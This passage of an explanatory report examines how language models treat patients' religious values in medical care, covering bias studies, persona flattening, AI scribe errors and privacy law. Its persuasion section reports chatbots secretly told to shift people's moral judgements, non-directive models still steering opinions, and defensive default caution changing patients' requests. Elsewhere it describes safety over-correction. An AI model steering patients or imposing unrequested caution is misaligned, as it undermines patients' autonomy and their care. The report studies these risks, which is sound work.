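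In a more realistic test, Jia's team changed demographic labels in real, anonymised case reports and found that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations shifted in a discriminatory direction 90% of the time. They don't say whether any of those labels were religious.

The researchers attribute the result on religion to "safety over-correction", meaning that safety training teaches models to treat religion as a risky subject and so to refuse requests they should support. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers excluded any answer that made no valid choice, so outright refusals could not have raised the score, and they give no refusal rates. The models may instead have learned from text in which hospital staff describe religious requests as obstacles to routine care.

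Models made fewer discriminatory choices when their associations were stronger, since the odds ratios in the results are well below 1 (0.166 for race, for example). The abstract states the opposite, that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. The researchers also use over-correction to explain this result, suggesting that obvious bias triggers a safety filter while subtle bias does not. That could be true, but if safety training can produce both too much discrimination and too little, someone needs to test the explanation directly.

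The models were also old by December 2026. The team ran its main tests between May and July 2025, on models including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Qwen3 small enough to run on a phone. Newer models may do better, though size alone did not remove the bias within the Qwen3 family. Asking GPT-4o to be fair and impartial lowered its average association score by 0.26, but the researchers did not report trying this on the decision task, where the results for religion were worst.

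### What a religious label changes

A patient's religion doesn't affect which heart valve is failing, so mentioning it shouldn't change a model's diagnosis. Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested this in *Calibrated?* with 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They added one sentence to each question, such as "The patient is Catholic", "The patient is Muslim" or "The patient is atheist", and compared nine models' answers with and without it.

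Adding a religious label alone usually lowered accuracy slightly. GPT-5.1, the strongest model, answered 89.2% of the original questions correctly and lost 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points with a religious label, or roughly 15 to 20 questions. The largest loss was 2.4 points, for a small medical model when patients were labelled Muslim. One small model did slightly better with each of the three labels.

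Some of this loss probably has nothing to do with religion. Adding that the patient "identifies as heterosexual" lowered GPT-5.1's score by 0.8 points and another medical model's by 2.65, the latter a larger drop than any religious label caused in any model. Any irrelevant sentence may be a distraction. The word "homosexual" lowered scores more, by 7.2 points in the worst case, and combining it with a religion sometimes lowered them further. The small medical model lost 1.1 points when the patient was Catholic, 2.4 when homosexual and 5.6 when both. GPT-5.1, however, lost less with that combination than with "homosexual" alone.

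Testoni and Calixto also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Calibration matters if a hospital lets a system handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor. Religious labels made calibration somewhat worse in most models but slightly better in GPT-5.1.

Each exam question in Testoni and Calixto's test had one correct answer, whatever the patient believed. A model that ignored religious labels completely would therefore lose no marks for it, but it would serve a Jehovah's Witness about to have surgery badly.

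Models can also give a religious label too much weight. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts described each person as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion. The researchers collected 432 emails around May and June 2025, using free versions of the models. Only 12–18% of the emails had no religious framing, depending on the model and the purchase. These included every email in which neither person had a stated religion. When at least one person did, only about one email in ten had no religious framing.

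The most worrying emails went to clients whose religion the prompt did not mention. In 21 of 27 combinations of model, subject and religious adviser, the email appealed to the adviser's own faith. An assistant in a Catholic hospital could make a similar mistake if its instructions described the hospital's mission. It might talk to an atheist about God's plan, or read Catholic doctrine into a Hindu patient's vague answer. The financial study can't show how likely this is, because a request for an email from a "Muslim financial advisor" could reasonably be read as a request to mention Islam.

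These results seem to contradict AllFaith's because the two studies used different prompts. Models mostly left religion out when the prompt didn't mention it, as in AllFaith, but built the message around a religion when the prompt named one. Both behaviours would be a problem in a patient interview. An assistant may never give a patient the chance to mention her faith, or may talk about Hinduism because a patient says she is Hindu, when she wanted to talk about her daughter.

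The researchers also had opposite standards for a good answer, since Wingate's team counted the absence of religion as bias and Khan's team counted its presence as bias. An assistant talking to a patient can avoid much of this disagreement by asking her what part her religion plays in the decision.

### Why models give a group one voice

Language models learn to produce likely text, which may explain why they oversimplify people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, describe two problems. First, text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. When a page mentions "a blind person", its author may well be sighted, so a model asked to speak as a blind person can imitate what others say about blind people. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most probable words, so it tends to give the most common view in a group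 and leave out the others.

The researchers tested this with 3,200 people and four models, including GPT-4. They asked members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, questions such as what it is like to belong to their group in America. They also asked outsiders and the models to answer as if they belonged to these groups. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members said about themselves. One model, answering as a person with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by writing that it might not be able to see the border.

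The models' answers also varied less than people's, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the setting that makes output more random did not solve this, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

The researchers did not test religious identities, and they ran the models in the summer of 2023. They expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict internet text, but say they make no claim about models trained in other ways. Companies now do much further training. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and still found systematic differences in how they portrayed demographic groups. Two of the five were worse than a random baseline at reproducing people's opinions.

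Religion seems likely to produce the same problem. Outsiders write a great deal about what Muslims or Jehovah's Witnesses believe, and official teaching is easier to find online than the private doubts of an 80-year-old churchgoer. A model that had to guess the wishes of an unconscious Catholic might draw on both kinds of text and assume that the patient follows every rule. An assistant that interviews a patient needs to guess less because it has her own words, but it could still fill the gaps in a short answer with the most common view in her religion.

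Flattening could also make developers' tests of their systems unreliable. Simulated patients are easy to generate, and Rahman and colleagues already used synthetic conversations to train their emergency department agent. If a developer asked a model to play 100 devout Catholics, it might produce the same patient over and over. An assistant could pass that test and still misreport someone like Teresa.

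Some developers have responded by building chatbots for a single tradition. Brown describes hyder.ai, which draws on Shia Islamic sources and is designed to show where scholars disagree instead of presenting one ruling as binding on everyone. Its founder, Raza Merchant, says general models often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Such a system could help a patient who wants to know what her tradition teaches about feeding tubes. But it would be no better than a general model at identifying which scholar she follows, if any.

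### Can a conversation change what a patient wants?

Short conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements when the chatbot is instructed to shift them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 53 young people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each one was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. After each of the other cases, they chatted with a second chatbot about unrelated matters.

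If a participant's rating was above the midpoint, the chatbot argued for leniency. Those ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings for the other cases barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to influence them.

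The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because people who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time anyway. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, so they would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, it is much easier to change someone's rating of a stranger's nepotism by half a point than to change a belief about God that they have held for sixty years.

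A hospital assistant would not be instructed to persuade anyone, so *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) is a more relevant experiment. It studied spoken conversations in which the model had different instructions for different groups of participants, including a non-directive version. In every group, opinions shifted significantly compared with those of people who did not talk to the model. Telling an assistant not to take sides may therefore not be enough to prevent steering.

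But a conversation with anyone might have had a similar effect. The comparison group didn't discuss the subject at all, so the experiment can't separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking aloud. Teresa worked out what she thought about a ventilator partly because someone asked her, and nobody would want to prevent that. To measure how much an AI interviewer steers people, researchers would need to compare it with a nurse or chaplain asking the same questions.

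Models also differ in how much they encourage people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that models' persuasive techniques depended much more on the topic and the model than on how the user talked. In conversations about mental health, models relied heavily on encouragement and affirmation, Qwen3 substantially more than Claude Sonnet 4. Such encouragement could influence a religious patient without any argument. If she says that God will heal her and the assistant praises her strong faith, she may then find it harder to admit that she is frightened and would like to stop treatment.

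*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in actual medical care that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. This changed what they asked their doctors for, and they were less satisfied, found communication with the doctor less smooth, and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The researchers attribute the direction of these changes to the defensive safeguards that developers build into models, whose aims may differ from the health system's. A patient with a religious objection to treatment could meet similar default caution, though the experiment did not test religious choices.

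Chatbots don't always persuade people about their health. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) cites a study in which a three-minute chatbot conversation about the HPV vaccine did no better than a factsheet that took as long to read. People deciding about a vaccine or a screening test are usually well and can take their time. A seriously ill patient may be tired, frightened and alone with the assistant, and she may assume that it speaks for the hospital. These experiments don't show whether that would make her easier to influence or make her hold her beliefs more firmly.

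## Do a patient's stated values change what the model tells the clinician?

Suppose the assistant's note about Teresa is accurate, and the emergency doctor gives it to a second language model and asks how to treat her pneumonia. The reply might mention her faith and her son's wedding but give the same advice the model would give for anyone with the same scans. The doctor would have trouble noticing this, because she would see only the answer about Teresa.

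### How far the advice moves

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Sanjay Basu measured whether a patient's stated values change what a model tells the clinician. He started with 98,759 anonymised notes about patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, and used software to turn a few of them into 22 short case descriptions. The experiment used two of these, one about a patient having chemotherapy and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Neither came from the software's category for end-of-life care.

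Basu gave each case 13 endings. One stated no preference. The other 12 were remarks by the patient, two on each of six subjects: involvement in the decision, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. In February 2026, four models received every combination of case and ending once, for a total of 2 × 13 × 4 = 104 trials. Each model had to make a recommendation, score how aggressive it was from 1 (most conservative) to 5, and state whether it had acknowledged the patient's values.

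A model's default orientation is its average score when the patient states no preference. Its sensitivity is the distance its score moves from that default, divided by the four points between the ends of the scale:

Sensitivity = |score with the patient's remark − default score| / 4

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, had a default of 2. If a patient asks to live as long as possible and the score rises to 4, the sensitivity is |4 − 2| / 4 = 0.5. Claude's average for that remark was also 0.5. Basu expected eight of the 12 remarks to make treatment either more or less aggressive, and he counted how many of the eight changed the score in the direction he expected.

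| Model | Default score | Average shift in points | Share of four-point scale | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |

In the models' self-reports, they acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. In the article's text, Basu gives this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift, apparently after dividing by four twice. The correct range is 13% to 27%.

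Even the corrected figures understate how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, so it can't score above 0.25 for a patient who wants gentler treatment. The averages also include the four remarks about involvement and burden, which Basu did not expect to change how aggressive the treatment was. Without them, the average shifts are roughly 15% to 30%. Claude and Gemini failed to move in the right direction five times between them, and each time the score didn't change. In four of those cases, the patient wanted gentler or cheaper care and the model was already near the bottom of the scale.

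A small shift may also be medically appropriate. Someone with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies probably still needs a heart test, and a good doctor would recommend one. No clinician judged how much the advice should have changed, and none checked the scores that the models gave themselves. A model could have completely rewritten its recommendation without changing its score. The ranking of the four models is also tentative, because it is based on only two cases and one attempt at each combination.

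None of the 12 remarks was religious, and an aggressiveness scale would measure many religious values poorly. A Jehovah's Witness may want the most aggressive surgery available but refuse red cells. Her score could be 5 whether or not she mentioned that refusal, so it could miss the change that matters, the removal of transfusion from the plan. The finding about acknowledgement probably applies better to religious values, because it doesn't depend on the kind of value. A doctor who reads that the advice "takes the patient's faith into account" can test that by removing the patient's statement, asking again and comparing the two answers.

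### Six attempted remedies

Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the patient with chest discomfort. Under the standard instructions, the model's scores moved by a total of eight points across the 12 remarks. When the model first had to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected its decision, the total was seven. This change did not help, though it is probably the one a hospital would try first.

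Four of the other changes raised the total to 11 points. Having the model score each treatment option against several criteria also improved direction, from four of the eight remarks to five, and so did having it report its default leanings before giving advice. Asking the model what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values did not improve direction. Neither did giving it worked examples, even though they stated outright that a patient who puts quality of life first should get less aggressive care.

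In the sixth remedy, a model acting as an ethics auditor criticised the recommendation in a second step. The total stayed at eight, unsurprisingly, because the experiment never passed the criticism back. This remedy is useful mainly as an accidental measure of noise, because its first step repeated the standard instructions word for word and two of the 13 scores still changed. Listing the patient's values also changed two scores. None of the six remedies had a statistically significant effect, and a larger experiment might rank them quite differently.

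### The values a model starts with

If a patient's words change the model's advice only a little, the advice depends largely on the model's default. A group of experts at the RAISE Symposium, a meeting on responsible AI in healthcare, has proposed that medical AI systems carry labels disclosing their built-in values, like nutrition labels on food. Basu's results suggest that one number per model wouldn't be enough, since GPT-5.2's default was 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the patient with cancer.

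Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred models' values from their choices instead of asking for scores. They gave 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options and a statement of what the patient or surrogate wanted. The team had already labelled each option by whether it promoted, violated or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For instance, holding a psychiatric patient against his will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

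The labels become numbers (+1 for promotes, 0 for neutral, −1 for violates). For each principle, the researchers subtract the second option's number from the first's to get a difference, D. They then look for the four weights, w, that best explain the choices:

Log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

A model that keeps choosing what the patient wants, at the expense of the other principles, gets a large weight on autonomy. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

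Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the doctors as a group. It was between 6.1% and 12.8% for four outliers, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the group than individual doctors were. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, paid for part of the research.

The principle of autonomy protects a patient who refuses treatment because of her faith, so a model that gives it little weight might advise the doctor to press her to reconsider. But the study did not measure how much weight models give to religious reasons, and its percentages depend heavily on how the options were labelled. When other doctors relabelled the options, only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four principles. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors.

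The models were also very consistent. Chandak's team put each dilemma to each model ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. The doctors disagreed much more, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option had more than 70% support among them. A patient who is unhappy with one doctor's view of her refusal of treatment on religious grounds can ask to see another. But if every doctor in a hospital consults the same model, the second may give her the same advice, and asking the model again is unlikely to change it.

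As in Basu's experiment, the written explanations were more balanced than the decisions, usually mentioning values on both sides before giving the model's usual answer. The models did respond to changes in the case itself. In a further test of three models, reversing the sentences that expressed the value conflict changed 23% of decisions, compared with under 9% when the researchers only reworded those sentences and 3% when they changed nothing. Some of the decisions that stayed the same after the reversal probably should have, because the medical facts had not changed.

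### Would another model give the same advice?

Two models often agree about an ethical question, but not reliably. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), an audit of five models, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues gave each model 60 short dilemmas. On average, two models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time, compared with a little over half expected by chance. All five agreed on 32 of the 59 dilemmas that every model answered. On dilemmas involving autonomy, pairs of models agreed 75.8% of the time.

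One small, old model, Llama-3-8B, accounted for much of the disagreement. In 13 dilemmas, only its answer differed from the others, and in 12 of those its answer was no. The published counts imply that the other four models agreed with one another 86% to 88% of the time. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore face less variation than the headline figure suggests, but its choice would still change the answer to about one dilemma in eight.

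The dilemmas were only about 18 words long, and two-thirds of them concerned technology, research or public policy instead of ordinary clinical practice. Mitsuyama and colleagues also set no correct answers, so a model that disagrees with the others may be right. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' reasons in seven dilemmas where all five had answered no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. A doctor who learns only that several models advise against a treatment may not discover that one based its advice on the patient's wishes and another on the risk.

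An older experiment shows why agreement between models is weak reassurance. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 cases about patient autonomy, such as whether an ambulance crew should take a man with chest pain to hospital after he has refused. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.1 mostly agreed with one another, but they matched the majority of a panel of five doctors in only 22 to 27 cases, and guessing would have matched about 22.

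After the researchers repeatedly revised their instructions, the models matched the doctors in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. But the researchers used those same cases to revise the instructions, so the improvement might not extend to new ones. All three models are also long out of date. Still, the experiment gives a hospital a reason to compare its model's answers with those of people who know its patients, including chaplains, before treating a second model as a second opinion.

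### What AI notes leave out or alter

A model that advises a doctor can use only the patient values it is given, and these increasingly come from notes that other software has drafted. An AI scribe records a consultation and writes a note for the clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. In 31.3% of the notes, they found at least one error that AI reviewers tried and failed to refute.

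One scribe described examining a rash during a telephone call, although the doctor had said that examining the patient was impossible. In another consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly taken it back. A patient who thinks aloud about her faith is likely to take things back too. If Teresa said "no machines" and then "well, a few days would be all right", a similar error would give her doctor a note that recorded her refusal but omitted that she would accept a few days.

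Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on how strict they made the reviewers. Their company sells tools for evaluating AI, so it has an interest in finding that scribes need checking. But two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 errors they sampled.

Omissions are harder to count than inventions. They made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in earlier audits but only 23% in this one. Rates per sentence look much smaller. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports that AI notes omitted important content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. At that rate, a conversation of 100 sentences would lose material from three or four of them. Whether that matters depends on whether those sentences include a statement of the patient's values, such as "if God is calling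 me".

There seems to be no published figure for how often AI scribes omit religious or spiritual content. The closest evidence concerns mental health, which is similarly personal. Ontario's auditor general reviewed the province's tests of 20 scribes on simulated consultations. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that 17 of them missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two tests, and six missed them in both. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the tests took place before the province recommended the products in 2024, so current scribes may do better.

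Scribes also translate what people say into clinical language. A psychiatrist quoted in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had asked whether a patient could hear any voices, and was pleased that the note read "denied auditory hallucinations". The researchers cautioned that such wording can imply a formal assessment that never took place. This rewording could do more harm to a patient who mentions that God spoke to her in prayer. Scribes can also replace specific phrases with broad ones in notes that are still rated highly. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them and generalisations in three, yet it rated every product's notes good or excellent.

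Clinicians' own notes are also imperfect, and on some measures worse than AI notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes and scored the AI notes higher for thoroughness, which included covering the issues important to the patient (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the clinicians' notes). The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 compared with 4.67). Clinicians can also remove personal detail that a scribe has kept. One clinician in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described shortening the patient's history when the draft contained more than was needed.

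People often leave out doubt when they write notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one example, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A note that left out Teresa's doubt in the same way would record "I'm not sure about two weeks" as a refusal or a consent.

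Software does not yet reliably catch omissions. In the same paper, the researchers removed facts from accurate notes and asked AI judges to score both versions. The judges gave the incomplete note the lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. They did much better with added or altered facts (79% to 94%). Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

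### A test of faithful conveyance

A hospital could test whether an assistant conveys religious values by changing one view the patient states and checking whether the note changes to match. This test goes further than the experiments that altered only a religious label.

Suppose researchers, chaplains and patients of several faiths write 100 conversations like Teresa's. They make three altered copies of each. One copy rewords what the patient says and keeps its meaning. In another, they change the condition she attaches to a treatment, so that she refuses machines after her son's wedding instead of "if God is calling me". The last copy replaces her religious reason with a non-religious one, such as not wanting to burden her family, and leaves her treatment wishes alone. The assistant summarises all 400 conversations, and reviewers compare each altered copy's note with the original's. The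 results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| What changed | What the note should do | Correct notes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Keep the same meaning | 95 of 100 |
| Condition | Give the new condition | 70 of 100 |
| Reason | Give the new reason and state the wishes just as firmly | 86 of 100 |

The five failures in the top row show how much the notes vary when nothing important has changed. Basu's experiment needed a comparison like this but included one only by accident.

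Suppose 22 of the 30 failures on conditions are omissions, where the note contains no condition, and the other eight are flattening, where the note replaces the patient's condition with "in line with Catholic teaching". An overall accuracy score would combine these failures, but they need different remedies.

The 14 failures on reasons could show unequal treatment. Suppose 12 notes state the wish less firmly when the reason is religious ("reluctant to accept a ventilator" instead of "refuses"), and only two when it is not. If the assistant treated both kinds of reason alike, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. It would therefore be good evidence that the assistant treats religious refusals as less firm.

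Before reading any notes, reviewers should list the facts each note must contain, since open-ended judgments can be unreliable. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), three palliative care doctors compared GPT-4o's answers to paired cases that differed in age, ethnicity or diagnosis, and agreed poorly about which answers were biased.

Scripted conversations can't show whether real patients would think the notes represent them accurately. Suppose 40 patients also talk to the assistant about their own care. Each then reads two unlabelled notes of the conversation, one by the assistant and one by a chaplain who has heard the recording, and corrects both until she would be content for a doctor to act on them. The patients leave 30 of the assistant's notes and 27 of the chaplain's unchanged. If reviewers then find that six of the assistant's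 30 unchanged notes omit a condition the patient had stated, only 24 of its 40 notes (60%) pass both checks. The reviewers would have to check the chaplain's notes in the same way before comparing the two. They should also ask the six patients about the missing condition, because some may have changed their minds.

Patients can already correct notes like these in ordinary care. *Supporting the Integration of the Existential Dimension Into Clinical Practice* describes cancer clinics at two Dutch hospitals where a spiritual counsellor talks with patients about what gives their lives meaning and writes a short synopsis. Patients can revise the synopsis, and it goes into their medical record only with their consent.

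The last stage would test whether the assistant's notes affect treatment decisions. Researchers would give one group of doctors the original notes and another group the same notes with the patient's stated conditions for treatment changed, then ask both groups when they would stop the ventilator. They would put the same question to any model that advises those doctors. If the answers were the same for both sets of notes, the condition the patient set would have been recorded without affecting her care. The hospital would also need to repeat the whole test whenever a supplier replaced the underlying model, and to report refusals of blood and other uncommon choices separately.

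## What duties and privacy rules apply to asking about religion?

American hospices must ask about patients' spiritual needs, while hospitals have more freedom to decide whom to ask and how. The law that protects a patient's answer may depend on where she gave it, especially in the United States, where a hospital's assistant and a public chatbot fall under different laws.

### Duties to ask

Federal rules require hospices that take payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to consider patients' spiritual needs. The care team has five days after a patient chooses hospice to identify these needs along with her physical and emotional ones (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The hospice must also assess the spiritual needs of the patient and her family, offer counselling consistent with their beliefs, and make reasonable efforts to arrange visits from clergy (eCFR,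 *§ 418.64 Condition of participation*, as of 14 August 2026). The family can decline the counselling.

Neither rule specifies who must ask. According to NHPCO's *Medicare Hospice Conditions of Participation* (2022), guidance from a hospice association, any "qualified and competent" member of the team may do the assessment, using whatever tool the hospice prefers. But counselling is a core service, and a hospice's own employees must routinely provide nearly all of it. An assistant could probably collect answers for a nurse or chaplain to discuss with the patient, but a hospice that left the whole job to software would struggle to show it had complied.

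Hospices must also report whether they asked, using a form called HOPE, which is unrelated to the spiritual history of the same name. Data collection began on 1 October 2025, according to *HOPE*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Under CMS's *HOPE Guidance Manual*, a hospice should answer "no" if the chart records only that the patient is a Baptist, because nobody has had a conversation with her. It should answer "yes" if a patient replies that she will discuss this only with her priest, because someone did ask. Any member of the hospice staff can start the discussion, in person or by phone.

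A "yes" on this form may mean very little for treatment. It records that staff asked "the patient and/or caregiver", so a hospice can answer yes after speaking only to the patient's husband. The form has separate questions about resuscitation, other life-sustaining treatment and going back to hospital, but staff could complete them all without asking how the patient's faith affects her view of a ventilator. The instructions are stricter about old answers. If a patient arrives with an order refusing resuscitation, the hospice can't count it until someone has confirmed it with her or the person responsible for her.

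These requirements seem fairly stable. CMS's *HOPE v1.01 to HOPE v1.02 Guidance & Item Set Change Table* lists no change to the spiritual question. HFMA's *FY 2027 Hospice Payment Rate Update Final Rule Summary* (2026), which covers the hospice rule of 3 August 2026, has no heading for spiritual assessment.

Hospitals have a looser duty. The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits many of them and inspects them against its own standards. Since January 2026, according to its *Accreditation 360* (2025), one of these standards has required hospitals to respect patients' values and beliefs and to accommodate their right to religious services. The requirement moved from another chapter with nothing added. A hospital can't easily respect beliefs it doesn't know about, but the requirement is weaker than an instruction to ask every patient.

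The Joint Commission's *Spiritual Beliefs and Preferences*, guidance for home care organisations, is more specific. Staff should evaluate the spiritual needs of people receiving end-of-life care or treatment for addiction, but each organisation decides how. Some hospitals already screen patients' spiritual needs electronically. The Joint Commission's *The Source* (2018) describes electronic screening questions that a nurse asks at admission, so that chaplains with little time can see the patients who most need them. An assistant could take over this screening without much change to current practice, but asking Teresa what she means by "if God is calling me" goes well beyond screening.

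### Religious data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal religious beliefs or concern health, unless an exception applies. Teresa's remark about machines reveals her religious beliefs and also concerns her health.

A hospital's note about a patient can fall under Article 9 even if it doesn't mention religion. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers information from which someone could deduce a protected fact. A note that a patient refuses red cells but accepts albumin would probably be covered, since many readers would conclude that she is a Jehovah's Witness.

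A hospital could use three of the exceptions:

- **Explicit consent.** The patient agrees to a stated use of her data and can withdraw her agreement later.
- **Provision of care.** The hospital needs the data to treat her, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for handling them.
- **Vital interests.** The data are needed to protect someone's life, and the patient can't give consent.

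The exception for care suits a question about ventilators better than one about how often Teresa goes to Mass, because the GDPR also limits organisations to the data they need for their purpose. Article 9 has another exception for religious bodies, but it covers only their members and people in regular contact with them, so a Catholic hospital couldn't rely on it for all its patients. Whatever exception it uses, the hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6. If it processes data about religion on a large scale, it will usually have to assess the privacy risks in advance.

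The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that sort individuals by using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer their religious beliefs. A voice assistant may interpret what Teresa says about God but may not guess her religion from the sound of her voice. Developers must also design conversational systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for that duty.

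The Act's heavier duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need outside assessment and AI that triages emergency patients. A model that recommended how to treat Teresa's pneumonia would probably qualify as such a device, but an assistant that only recorded her answers might not. Under strict conditions, developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which could help them check whether an assistant reports religious refusals less firmly than other refusals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and amending parts of the GDPR, so a hospital would need to check the current text and dates before relying on either law.

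### HIPAA and the rule on clergy

In the United States, the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers insurers, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle patient information on their behalf. If a hospital hires a company to run its assistant, the company must sign a contract limiting what it does with patients' answers. A public chatbot that Teresa uses by herself is normally outside HIPAA, even if she tells it the same things. But a doctor who pasted her note into that chatbot could break the law if the hospital had no such contract with the chatbot's owner.

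HIPAA has no equivalent of Article 9. Once Teresa's statement is in her record, it has much the same protection as her blood pressure readings, and staff can use it to treat her without asking her permission again. HIPAA does have a special rule for religious affiliation, but it makes that information easier to share.

A hospital may keep a directory listing each patient's name, location, general condition and religious affiliation. HHS's *Are hospitals able to inform the clergy about parishioners in the hospital*, guidance from the US health department last reviewed in January 2023, says a hospital may, for example, give a Methodist minister the names of its Methodist patients without the minister asking for anyone by name. Other visitors must ask for a patient by name, and the hospital can't tell them the patient's religion from the directory. The hospital must first tell patients about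 the directory and these disclosures and let them object. d3rx's *HIPAA Facility Directory and Disclosures to Family (45 CFR 164.510)*, a summary marked as verified on 23 May 2026, describes the rule the same way.

If a patient arrives unconscious, the hospital can still share directory information if this seems to be in her best interest and doesn't conflict with any known wish she has expressed. It must give her a chance to object as soon as practicable (HHS, 2003).

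Suppose Teresa is registered as Catholic but hasn't been to Mass since a quarrel with her priest. Unless she objects, the hospital may tell him that she is there. The directory rule doesn't allow it to tell him what she said about machines, because that isn't religious affiliation. An assistant that asks about religion should therefore keep a patient's affiliation separate from what she says about her treatment. If it filled in the directory from Teresa's conversation, her priest could make an unwelcome visit because of an answer she gave to guide her treatment.

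### Religious discrimination in care

Federal protection against religious discrimination in healthcare is patchy. The main ban, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not religion. A 2024 rule under it requires hospitals to look for discrimination in the software that supports their decisions about patients, but only on those grounds, so a hospital could comply without checking how its assistant writes about Jehovah's Witnesses.

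Other laws fill some of the gap. Medicare's rules forbid hospitals from restricting visitors because of religion. Some state laws go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, bars religious discrimination by businesses, including medical practices. A Jewish or Muslim patient may also have a federal claim if the hospital discriminated against her because of her ancestry or ethnicity.

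### Telling patients that they are talking to AI

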